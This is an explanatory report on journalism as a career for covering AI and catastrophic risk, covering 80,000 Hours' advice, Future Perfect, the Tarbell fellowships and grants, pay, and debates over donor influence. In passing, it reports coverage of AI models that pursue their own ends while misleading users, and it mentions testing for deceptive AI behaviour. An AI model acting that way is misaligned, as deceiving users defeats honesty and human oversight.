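# Journalism as a high-impact career for covering AI and global catastrophic risk

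## The argument for journalism, and who it applies to

80,000 Hours is a charity that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and whose donors fund much of the work on risks from AI. The charity's staff worry most about global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious worldwide harm from events such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. Most of the careers they recommend address these risks directly, through research or government. Journalism can help only indirectly, and 80,000 Hours has recommended it only with conditions.

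The conditions date from 2020, when Arden Koehler compiled *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* for 80,000 Hours, a charity that used "priority paths" to mean the careers it recommended most highly. Koehler asked six advisers which paths they thought were undervalued, including by 80,000 Hours itself, and presumed that a path named twice was worth including. In a version for the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours added that staff had then spent "a little time" looking into each idea. A place on the list therefore meant little more than two nominations and a quick look. This method was sensible for collecting ideas but weak for ranking them, since the question invited only favourable answers.

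In three short paragraphs, Koehler recommended journalism for much the same reasons as becoming a public intellectual: good journalists spread accurate information on important topics and give a platform to people and ideas that the public might not otherwise hear about. But Koehler noted that competition is stiff, especially for the long articles, books, podcasts and documentaries that suit complex ideas best, and that journalists can easily make things worse by directing attention the wrong way. Koehler concluded that journalism is a good fit for only a small number of people.

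Koehler did not lay the argument out step by step. Filled in, it seems to need four premises:

1. News coverage affects what the public and officials pay attention to.
2. Catastrophic risks get too little good coverage.
3. A reporter who takes the job in order to reduce those risks will cover them differently from whoever would otherwise have held it.
4. The difference changes somebody's decisions for the better.

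The claim about attention has the most support. In *Journalism*, a full career review for 80,000 Hours, Cody Fenwick gathered cases in which reporting plausibly led to a new law or a resignation. Fenwick also reports that several policy advocates found accessible mainstream articles very useful for explaining an issue to policymakers. Fenwick acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, though it comes from people who do the work.

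Koehler and Fenwick both assume that catastrophic risks get too little good coverage, but neither counted stories. Koehler remarked that the news media lean towards current events, and Fenwick expected journalism on the most pressing problems to remain a small part of the field. Their assumption is also dated, because both wrote before most of today's AI beat existed.

A motivated reporter's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with and without them, depends on whether they would do the job differently. Fenwick, who had worked in the industry, offered a partial argument that they would. Much journalistic work is duplicative, and newsrooms race to be first with facts, such as a candidate's choice of running mate, that readers could just as well learn a day later. Someone with other priorities could put those hours to better use if their editor allowed it. *Kelsey Piper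 on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) interviews a reporter at Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. Piper thought it mattered a great deal whom an outlet hired, and doubted that an AI desk would do any good without people from an effective altruist background. It was not obvious to Wiblin that someone straight out of college would write anything better than what people would otherwise have read.

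The last premise, that better coverage changes decisions, is the weakest. Fenwick conceded that the good effects in the review's examples might have happened anyway, and that 80,000 Hours had "struggled to find systematic studies of the impact of journalism". A footnote mentions one exception, a white paper funded by the Gates Foundation on the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. The review's examples were also picked because something happened after the coverage, so they cannot show how often nothing happens.

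### The career review

80,000 Hours published Fenwick's review in September 2022 and updated it in April 2023. It explains how a reporter might do good much more fully than the 2020 entry. Fenwick argues that coverage can advance good policies or help defeat bad ones, and that fear of exposure may restrain officials from misconduct. Readers may also donate or change careers in response. More broadly, a writer can model careful reasoning, promote concern for neglected groups such as animals, and bring new topics into public debate. Fenwick was also "especially excited" about journalism that informs people about effective altruism's ideas, but added that reporters can strengthen ideas by criticising them. Readers outside the movement may well find this reason less appealing than the others.

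The review rates journalism "sometimes recommended", meaning it will be the best option for some people with especially good personal fit. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who might hold it. Fenwick based the rating on what the charity calls a medium-depth investigation.

80,000 Hours adapts the three tests that effective altruists use for choosing problems to the choice of stories. A story is important if it concerns the wellbeing of many people, tractable if more attention could help to solve or ease the problem, and neglected if it gets less attention than its importance and tractability warrant. Neglect can end quickly. Fenwick called COVID-19 arguably neglected in early February 2020, and by April every outlet was covering it. A reporter who has to cover a crowded subject can still look for a neglected angle, such as the policies that would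 make the next pandemic less likely. Even in a war that seems hopeless, publicity might relieve a shortage of medical supplies. Fenwick called the tests very rough heuristics. They also assume that reporters choose their own stories, but newer reporters mostly take what editors assign.

80,000 Hours' public enthusiasm for journalism has since grown a little. In 2024, journalism was outside its main recommendations but was one of seven careers in *Particularly impactful career paths you might have overlooked*. By June 2026, it was one of two dozen entries in *Top career paths*, though without the "key bottleneck" label that six others carry. The site's menu listed it under "Other top paths", separately from the careers focused on AI, and the review behind the entry still has the rating "sometimes recommended".

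### One reporter's year in numbers

Piper's interview makes it possible to put rough numbers on the career. She told Wiblin and Harris that she published about four stories a week and that her median story drew perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 readers. Allow four weeks of holiday and the year has 48 working weeks, hence 192 stories. At 15,000 readers each they make 2.9 million readings, and at 20,000 they make 3.8 million. (Readings, not readers: a loyal follower might account for a hundred of them.)

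Multiplying a median by the number of stories gives only a rough total, because the true total depends on the mean, which Piper said she did not know. Her hits reached 100,000 people and her flops about 2,000. If one story in twenty was a hit and the others averaged 17,500, the total would rise to about 4.2 million. If the lower half of her stories all flopped and the upper half only just reached 17,500, the total would fall below 1.9 million, even though the median would be much the same.

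A remark in the interview hints that the mean was well above the median. Piper guessed, doing the sum in her head, that the foundation grant behind Future Perfect bought hundreds of views per dollar. The median-based total comes to only 44 to 59 readings per dollar, even counting only her $65,000 salary. Either a few very popular stories drew much of the section's readership, or her guess was too high.

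Even an exact total would leave the main question open. What matters is

*readings × share that lead someone to act × share of those actions that would not have happened anyway*

and nobody has measured the last two terms for Piper's work. Take 3.4 million readings and suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100,000 leads to a career change or a large donation. That makes 34 such decisions a year, which would be a remarkable record for one salary. If the rate is one in a million, and three quarters of those people would have got there through some other article, the year yields less than one. Both sets of assumptions seem perfectly believable, and they differ by a factor of forty.

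Piper did not rest her case on conversions. She thought that very few complicated ideas stick after one 2,000-word article, and that a single piece can at most interest someone enough to read more. She hoped that coverage would slowly make the subject familiar, so that when a young person announces a plan to work on AI safety, family and friends have heard of it and think it sensible, rather than taking it for a Silicon Valley apocalypse cult. Wiblin suggested that a dull story with few readers could also be worthwhile if one of them works at the World Bank and controls a budget. Piper replied that she had not thought about that in particular. The sum above leaves out both effects because they are hard to count.

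### Clicks, and attention that does harm

Readership also shapes what gets written. Outlets that depend on advertising or subscriptions want engaged readers, which pushes coverage towards dramatic events and partisan quarrels. 80,000 Hours concedes that this affects well-meaning reporters too, since a story that nobody reads rarely changes anything. Piper's most-read article was about why billionaires don't run for president, and was timed to the day of Howard Schultz's announcement. Readership was lowest, at 2,000, for her write-ups of global development studies.

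The evidence on catastrophic risk is more encouraging. Piper found that her pieces on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) drew far more readers than those on global poverty. According to the show notes for 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on aligning journalism, politics, and what matters most*, Klein, who helped to create Future Perfect, found that many of effective altruism's concerns were "like catnip for readers". Wiblin had the opposite experience with his own podcast, where nuclear war and pandemics were the hardest subjects to interest listeners in. Future Perfect also had a grant and no page-view targets, so its writers were free to find out what readers would tolerate, which a reporter on an ordinary commercial desk may not be able to do.

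Even when journalism gets attention, it can backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that careful, well-meant stories can provoke more backlash than support, lead policymakers to overcorrect, or spread a factual mistake. Fenwick's example of backlash is the public case for open borders, a phrase that opponents of immigration now use as an insult. In the discussion after Piper's interview, Harris worried that AI safety might become a partisan issue because the outlets covering it lean left. He pointed to a 2013 YouGov poll in which 55% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported unilateral cuts to the US nuclear arsenal. Whether such cuts make the country safer is largely a factual question, but many people seem to have answered it according to party loyalty.

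Some people who worry about AI fear that articles dwelling on how powerful AI systems have become could help to inspire an arms race to build them. Fenwick presented this as a hypothetical and cited no case of it, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Reporters can try to reduce the risk through their choice of angle, for example by writing about how a system failed its safety tests instead of how it beat its rivals. But they often have no say over their headlines, which many more people see than read the article. A report on a startling new system may well meet all three tests for stories (importance, tractability and neglectedness) and still lead readers to react in harmful ways, because the tests measure only how much attention to a problem could matter.

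### Jobs, pay and fit

All of this assumes that the would-be reporter finds a job. Journalism pays better than its reputation suggests. US reporters earned a median of $62,200 in May 2025, against $50,980 across all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. (Fenwick's review gives $48,370 for 2021.) But other jobs for people who write well pay more, with medians of $74,750 for public relations specialists and $90,390 for technical writers. Piper thought in 2019 that most people with the skills for her job could earn twice as much elsewhere.

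Pay also varies widely. According to My Next Move's *Local Salary Info for News Analysts, Reporters, & Journalists*, which uses the bureau's 2024 data, the lowest-paid tenth earn $34,590 or less and the highest-paid tenth earn $162,430 or more. Subject matter affects pay too. Business journalists who answered the survey in the Reynolds Center's *Business journalists see pay rise in 2025, publications hiring* (2025) had a median salary of $85,000.

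The number of jobs is less certain. Vince Nero's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (BuzzStream, 2026) compares two official counts. Employers had 39,250 journalists on their payrolls in 2025, down 39% from 1999, though the counting method changed during that period. The Census Bureau, which surveys households and so includes freelancers, found about 87,000 in 2024, more than in 2018 and roughly level since 2021. Together, the counts suggest that salaried jobs have become scarcer while the number of people working as journalists has held steady. This is bad for newcomers, because few people can live on freelancing alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, projects a further 4% fall in jobs between 2024 and 2034.

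Journalism job cuts continued in 2026. By 22 June, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026), a running tally in the trade magazine Press Gazette, had recorded 60 editorial departures at the Associated Press, about 66 layoffs at CBS News and a BBC plan to cut some 2,000 staff, not all of them journalists. Vox Media, Piper's employer in 2019, also laid people off. The technology titles of the publisher Future, which include TechRadar, stood to lose 45 editorial staff and gain 15 new roles. The Washington Post cut about a third of its workforce in February, and the Post's executive editor cited a steep decline in online traffic, according to Pew Research Center. Press Gazette's count of journalism jobs lost in the UK and US fell from about 6,000 in 2023 to 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025.

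Fenwick mostly asks people considering journalism practical questions about whether they write fast, whether strangers like what they write, and whether they can put up with night and weekend work and a shaky job market. Piper, who had blogged for about five years before Vox hired her, believed that most professional writers had an aptitude to begin with, and that writing differed from programming in this way. The career is at least easy to test, because it requires no advanced degree, a beginner can pitch freelance pieces while holding another job, and funders have begun to support newcomers through programs such as the Tarbell Fellowship. Someone who gives up after a few years can take the skills into research, policy or communications.

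The case for journalism is less clear for people with technical skills relevant to a catastrophic risk. Fenwick thought they probably had better options elsewhere. In the discussion after Piper's interview, Wiblin's colleague Michelle Hutchinson wondered whether some of them should enter journalism later, after a doctorate and some years in policy, as specialists on a subject such as AI. Wiblin liked the idea because a writer who knows a field well will probably improve on whatever else people could read about it. He most wanted an outspoken conservative to write about existential risk for a paper like the Wall Street Journal, and would be surprised if that were not among the best few options for someone able to do it.

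## The outlets and fellowships that employ AI reporters

Since 2018, two kinds of job have opened up for people who want to cover AI and other catastrophic risks full time. Some are at a handful of publications that treat these subjects as central. Others are at ordinary newsrooms, where outside funders pay the AI reporters' salaries. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from a single foundation, funds many of these newsroom posts.

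### Future Perfect

Vox opened Future Perfect on 15 October 2018 with a 14-month, $380,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) names six people who worked on it at the start, including Dylan Matthews, who led the section with the editor Elbert Ventura, and Kelsey Piper. They produced articles, a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the first year, Piper recalled hearing the first rumours of the section at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people about the grant.

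The Rockefeller money ran out in 2019, and other donors then funded the section. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. By August 2022 the section had nine staff.

Vox Media's *Future Perfect Fellow*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, lists roughly the same three tests for choosing stories as 80,000 Hours and adds a fourth question: in 10, 20 or 30 years, what will the staff wish they had spent more time covering? For AI, this question may be the most useful of the four because it gives writers a reason to cover a danger before it has produced any news.

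AI was not prominent at the launch. Matthews's example of a neglected subject was animal welfare, and Nieman Lab highlighted an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of extreme poverty and an article on epidemics from the opening pieces. AI later became a regular beat. In an undated advertisement, *Deputy Editor, Future Perfect*, Vox Media sought someone to manage three staff writers who together covered AI safety and policy, ethics, factory farming, housing and science. That sounds like one writer's worth of AI coverage at most. The 2026 advertisement listed AI and global health policy as the two subjects the section expected to "double down on".

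The same advertisement offered three one-year fellowships from July 2026, each paying $74,340 and funded by a grant from an unnamed donor. The section's managers also depend on such grants. According to Vox Media's *Editorial Director*, another 2026 advertisement, the editor who oversees Future Perfect also runs Vox's climate, health and biodiversity coverage and helps write proposals for grant-funded projects.

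The section's future has since become harder to predict. James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems completed its purchase of Vox in July 2026. Six weeks later, the site laid off four employees and narrowed its coverage to changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world, according to *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026). Katz's source said the layoffs had nothing to do with the sale. An editor could fit AI under at least three of the five coverage areas, but neither AI nor catastrophic risk is listed explicitly.

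Two of the section's senior people have left for Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Matthews left in October 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*), and Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director, followed in August 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*). The moves support Fenwick's claim that the skills carry over to other work. They also mean that the foundation paying to train AI reporters has been hiring experienced ones from a newsroom.

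### Transformer, The Argument and Machine Gods

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center. It covers "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, for decision-makers in government and industry. Shakeel Hashim, formerly a news editor at The Economist, became one of Tarbell's journalists in residence in 2024. The residency turned into a permanent job as Transformer's editor, according to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page that Tarbell posted on the donation platform Manifund in 2025.

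At that time Transformer had a little over 6,000 subscribers. Tarbell hoped to raise this to more than 40,000, with a staff of five publishing several times a week. The case for Transformer rests more on who reads it than on how many people do. Tarbell points out that the New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times have cited it, which is some evidence that it reaches people outside the AI safety world. But one admirer, commenting on the fundraising page, called the newsletter critical infrastructure "for the community", and that community is a rather different readership from ministers and chief executives.

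The Argument, a centre-left magazine whose columnists include Matthew Yglesias, has a looser connection with AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million in June 2025 for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That description doesn't mention AI, so the full $1 million shouldn't be counted as spending on AI reporting, though the magazine has since run a piece on why people need to be able to sue AI companies.

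Machine Gods is the newest of the three and has the best-known journalists. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to host the podcast Hard Fork, planned to launch it with NPR in October 2026 as a free, twice-weekly video programme. Tarbell gave it $480,000, $100,000 more than Rockefeller spent launching Future Perfect, not adjusted for inflation. Newton had already worked with Tarbell through the newsletter Platformer. A grant like this pays for more coverage by people who already had large audiences, but does little for a newcomer looking for a first job.

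### How the Tarbell Fellowship works

Newcomers are more likely to get in through the Tarbell Fellowship. Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022, after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people to start charities. The fellowship lasts a year. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page sets out the timetable for the 2027 intake:

1. Candidates apply between 28 September and 22 November 2026.
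2. Selected applicants do a work test in December or January.
3. Tarbell interviews candidates in January and February.
4. Newsrooms interview them in February and March, and Tarbell announces the fellows in late March.
5. From 7 June to 6 August the fellows take a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. A week together in person follows, provisionally from 16 to 20 August.
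6. From September 2027 to May 2028 each fellow works as a reporter in a host newsroom. Some can extend for another year.

A candidate therefore has to satisfy an editor as well as Tarbell. The editor probably cares more about clean copy and good sources than about the candidate's views on extinction, so the fellowship is a fair test of whether someone is suited to the work. The test is also slow, since someone who applied in November 2026 would finish the placement a year and a half later.

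Tarbell has raised its fellows' pay sharply. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) offered $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows with at least five years' experience. For 2027, the ranges are $75,000 to $120,000, or $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows, who now need seven years' experience. Even the lowest-paid 2027 fellow will earn more than the median American reporter did in May 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the fellows' advantage, because most of the host newsrooms are in expensive cities such as London, New York and San Francisco. Tarbell rarely sponsors visas, so candidates normally need to have the right to work in the host's country already.

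The fellowship classes have grown too. The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and Tarbell's fundraising page set a target of 20 for 2026, five of them senior. Twenty is few compared with the tens of thousands of journalists employed in the US, but most of those journalists don't cover AI. A newsroom's AI desk may have only a few people, so one extra reporter can change what it can do.

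*Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists Bloomberg, the Guardian, MIT Technology Review and Time among the hosts of Tarbell's 2025 class of fellows. CBS News has since taken a fellow. Tarbell names Harry Booth at Time, Aisha Down at the Guardian, Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post and Rocket Drew at The Information among its past placements.

In 2025 Tarbell reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed at their host outlets with Tarbell still paying, or had left journalism for work that Tarbell considered impactful. Tarbell had arranged only 25 early-career placements by then, so 42% probably represents between five and ten people, and one or two different hiring decisions would have changed the figure substantially. Tarbell also reported it before the 2025 class, by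 far its largest up to then, had finished.

### The grants and where the money comes from

Tarbell also funds individual reporting projects. Its grants have ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and go to freelancers, staff reporters and small teams. By 2025 they had supported more than 25 projects, including an investigation of the arms company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, and a series on AI's energy use in MIT Technology Review. A grant may be a more realistic start for a beginner than the fellowship, because it doesn't require giving up another job.

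It is less clear how much Tarbell has spent on them. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, a summary drafted partly by AI, puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. Tarbell's fundraising page gives $400,000 as roughly one year's budget for reporting grants. In either case, the figure almost certainly doesn't include the fellowship, because stipends for the 2025 class alone must have cost more.

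Many of these stories are not about catastrophic risk. A fundraising page on the donation site Every.org, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists a dozen that Tarbell is proud to have supported. Judging by their headlines, three deal directly with severe dangers, one with engineered pandemics and two with how to test AI systems for safety. The others cover topics such as gambling bots, child safety, a federal agency's interest in Elon Musk's chatbot and a leading scientist's move from the United States to China. Tarbell presumably chose the list to appeal to a broad public, so the share of all its stories that deal with severe dangers may be higher. Still, a fellow who hopes to write only about catastrophic risk would probably be disappointed.

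In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole teams and programmes. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported its pledge to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may run to millions. One of the first two grants went to Machine Gods. The other, worth $250,000, went to NPR's Power and Influence team to cover how AI interacts with money and politics. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the priorities for the rest, which include scrutiny of the leading AI companies, investigations of lobbying, AI policy in Washington, London and Brussels, and developments in China.

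The two grants used about 7% of the pledge. If Tarbell took 20 fellows in 2027, five of them senior, their pay at the advertised rates would total $1.7 million to $2.5 million, so the $10 million pledge would cover four to six such classes. If Tarbell spends the money as planned, many of the new AI reporting jobs in 2027 may be ordinary posts on grant-funded desks, open to people who never held a fellowship.

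Nearly all of this rests on one donor. Trace, a public database of AI safety grants, has its own page on the centre, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which by autumn 2026 recorded $25,993,457 in income since 2022:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
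| Seven individuals | $39,193 | under 1% |

The total is approximate. It still includes $28,650 from six individuals, which Tarbell returned in September 2026 after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists seven donors who do not appear in the database, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Their gifts would have to be very large to lower Coefficient Giving's share by much. The risk for reporters is that the fellowship, the grants and Transformer could all shrink in the same year if one foundation changed its priorities.

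The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting around the world, runs an AI Accountability Fellowship that pays journalists to carry out a reporting project on how governments and companies use AI. It does not place them in a new newsroom, so it suits people who already have an outlet and a story, whereas Tarbell's fellowship can provide both training and a place in a newsroom. The Pulitzer fellowship focuses more on harms that AI systems already cause, for example through policing or welfare decisions, and less on future catastrophe. The centre also draws on other donors. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists worldwide report on AI, about as much as Tarbell gave to Machine Gods alone.

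### How good are the fellows?

The most detailed praise comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Several fellows had interviewed him for articles, and in September 2025 he wrote on Manifund that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions. He said they had read the paper and pressed him on the limits of the work, and that their articles contained far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He added that by "better" he did not mean that they shared his opinions.

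Hobbhahn's judgment is some evidence, because a researcher is well placed to notice mistakes about his own research. But he was judging from memory, knew which reporters were fellows, and was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation. His field is also the one Tarbell trains people in. Nobody seems to have given experts AI stories by fellows and other reporters, with the bylines removed, and asked them to count the errors.

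In a November 2025 guide for donors, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said he was not sure that AI journalism required more investment or that people trying to enter it needed fellowships, since he never ran short of technology reporting to read. Yet he also thought that society needed better journalism and said he would be "fine with giving a bunch more funding". These views can both hold if there are plenty of AI stories but too few good ones, in which case a fellowship should be judged by whether it improves the average quality of coverage rather than by how many reporters it adds.

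Marcus Abramovitch, who gave Tarbell $7,500, thought it wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective in doing so, though he admitted he had not done many calculations. Tarbell's costs go beyond stipends to training, grants, residencies, a publication and about a dozen staff. A donor would need to know the full cost of each additional reporter who stays on the beat, and the data behind the 42% figure are too limited and too old to show that.

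All three men move in circles that already worry about AI risk, and two of them gave money. Critics outside those circles have focused on the donors' motives. OpenAI, for instance, complained privately to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written a story about the company (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

### Would the reporting have happened anyway?

There are now dozens of funded AI reporting posts, up from a few in 2018, and they pay decently. It is harder to say whether they have increased the amount of good AI reporting, because funded stories might have been published anyway.

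NBC News took on its fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. A company about to cut staff would probably not have created an extra AI post with its own money, so the donors very likely paid for a reporter who would not otherwise have been there. The fellow's story, which revealed that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it, might well have come out anyway, because those nonprofits had every reason to tell another journalist. The fellow may have published the news weeks sooner, reported it better, or found something that nobody else would have found.

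A richer newsroom might have hired an AI reporter anyway, in which case a donor who funds one is in effect paying for other things the newsroom does with the money it saves. Senior fellows already have strong track records, and most would presumably have stayed in journalism without the fellowship. Nathaniel Popper, a Tarbell resident in 2024, came from the New York Times and went on to an editor's job at Bloomberg. The residency may have changed what he worked on, but he was already a journalist. The fellowship is more likely to change the path of someone near the start of a career, though the later work of early-career fellows is also the hardest to predict.

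Tarbell could answer part of the question using its own admissions records. It must know from each year's work tests and interviews which candidates narrowly missed a place. It could follow them and the fellows who narrowly got in for two or three years, and compare how many in each group still cover AI and what they have published. If the candidates who missed out did almost as well, the fellowship makes much less difference than it appears to.

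## Whether donors' money slants the coverage

On 15 October 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, an article by its Tarbell fellow about subpoenas that OpenAI had sent to its critics. According to the article, at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, which they described as overly broad and apparently meant to intimidate. OpenAI, then in a legal battle with Elon Musk, suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to him.

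OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. Tani, who reported the complaint in Semafor that December, wrote that the company objected to who had paid for the article, not to the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, appeared in the story and had also given money to Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked.

The subpoenas were already public knowledge. Tani credits NBC with breaking the news, but a lawyer for the AI safety nonprofit Encode had described his own subpoena in a viral post the weekend before. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) covered it for the news site Puck on 14 October, so another outlet's reporter also found the subject newsworthy. The institute's gift was also small, at about 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, so it is hard to believe it produced the story. Still, readers of an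 article about a group's grievance should know if that group helps to pay the writer, and in this case they found out because the company under scrutiny complained.

### What a firewall can and cannot stop

Donors could influence coverage by telling reporters what to write. They could also pick reporters who already share their outlook, or fund reporting on one subject and not on others. Reporters could also go easy on their donors without being asked. An editorial firewall, a rule that donors have no say over what reporters cover or how, deals only with direct instructions.

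The evidence suggests that neither Tarbell nor its donors tell reporters what to write. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms, according to Abu-Fadel. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. All of them have an interest in saying so, but even The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely hostile article, concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving reporters orders.

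The Dossier's better argument is that Tarbell doesn't need to edit anyone's copy if it can choose whom to pay. Tarbell's recruitment lends this some support. To fill the 2025 class, it advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" and told them that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". For the next class, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Tarbell Fellow* (2025), posted on a job board for Black journalists, sought people "who want to delve into the AI beat". Tarbell may have changed its criteria, or it may have tailored the advertisements to their audiences. It says that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not on ideology, and the host newsrooms also have a say.

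Journalism's usual rules openly allow donors to choose the subject they fund. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, keeps news decisions separate from revenue but permits donations for coverage of particular topics. In its appeal to donors on Manifund, Tarbell says it wants reporting on AI to have at least the urgency of reporting on climate change. It lists journalists' scepticism about severe AI risks among the reasons important stories go unreported. A donor who funds this work is plainly trying to change what the news covers, even if they never contact a reporter.

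The same thing can happen at a whole publication. The staff of the newsletter Transformer promise in *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that funders neither choose nor review stories, and that the staff will disclose the relationship when they report on a funder. They also state a core view that AI might soon reshape society and could pose risks on a societal scale. Coefficient Giving can follow these rules completely and still fund a publication whose staff see AI this way.

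Self-censorship is harder to detect. A fellow who hopes for a second funded year has an obvious reason to avoid investigating Coefficient Giving, and disclosing the funding doesn't reveal which stories a fellow chose not to write. Tani notes that fellows have criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring because the foundation has ties to Anthropic. Politico has run a series of critical stories about the foundation itself, and a similar investigation by a Tarbell fellow would be much better evidence of independence.

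Disclosure may also lapse once a grant has ended. In November 2026 the New York Times ran an essay on Anthropic without mentioning that the writer had received $50,000 earlier that year from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic investor, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site ZeroHedge. There is no direct evidence that the money affected the essay.

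### The Washington Examiner's review

Tarbell advertised its 2025 fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by that year's fellows and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not say how many articles it had read, how many dealt with each topic or how it had sorted them.

The subjects it listed included chatbots that might encourage self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. Only one, the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users, is clearly about loss of control. Most of the others are standard subjects for any AI reporter, so if the donors wanted many stories about human extinction, they got few.

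The main problem is that the Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters. If 60% of the fellows' stories dwelt on harm, for example, that would suggest a slant only if the figure for other reporters were lower, such as 40%. The Examiner argued that negative headlines attract more readers and often suit effective altruists' concerns. But reporters without donor support also want readers, so they have the same reason to write gloomy stories. The Examiner also acknowledged that a handful of the fellows' stories were positive. The fellow at the South China Morning Post, for example, wrote about a Chinese company whose research had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study of how flattering chatbots may harm mental health.

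Crosson told the Examiner that fellows and their hosts had complete autonomy from Tarbell. He told Semafor it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. That is a fair reply to OpenAI, but a donor can influence which subjects a newsroom covers even when its reports are accurate.

Tani thought that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", but that editors might want to think twice about reporters paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view when trust in the media was at a record low. (Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.) His concern applies even if the coverage isn't slanted, since readers may distrust a story because of who paid for it. An editor could reasonably answer that without outside funding, the newsroom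 often wouldn't have another AI reporter.

### The opposite complaint

The Pulitzer Center also complains about money in AI journalism, but it thinks talk of extinction serves the industry, whereas the Examiner treats such talk as an attack on it. *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the centre's September 2026 announcement of its new fellows, accused Big Tech of capturing the media through grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Such narratives might help the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and drawing attention away from the damage they already do.

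The announcement names no company, grant or article, so its claims are hard to test. It makes two claims that need separate evidence, that technology companies fund newsrooms and that they promote stories about extinction. The first is certainly true, but the known grants mostly pay for software and engineers, and there is little sign that these grants have paid for stories about extinction.

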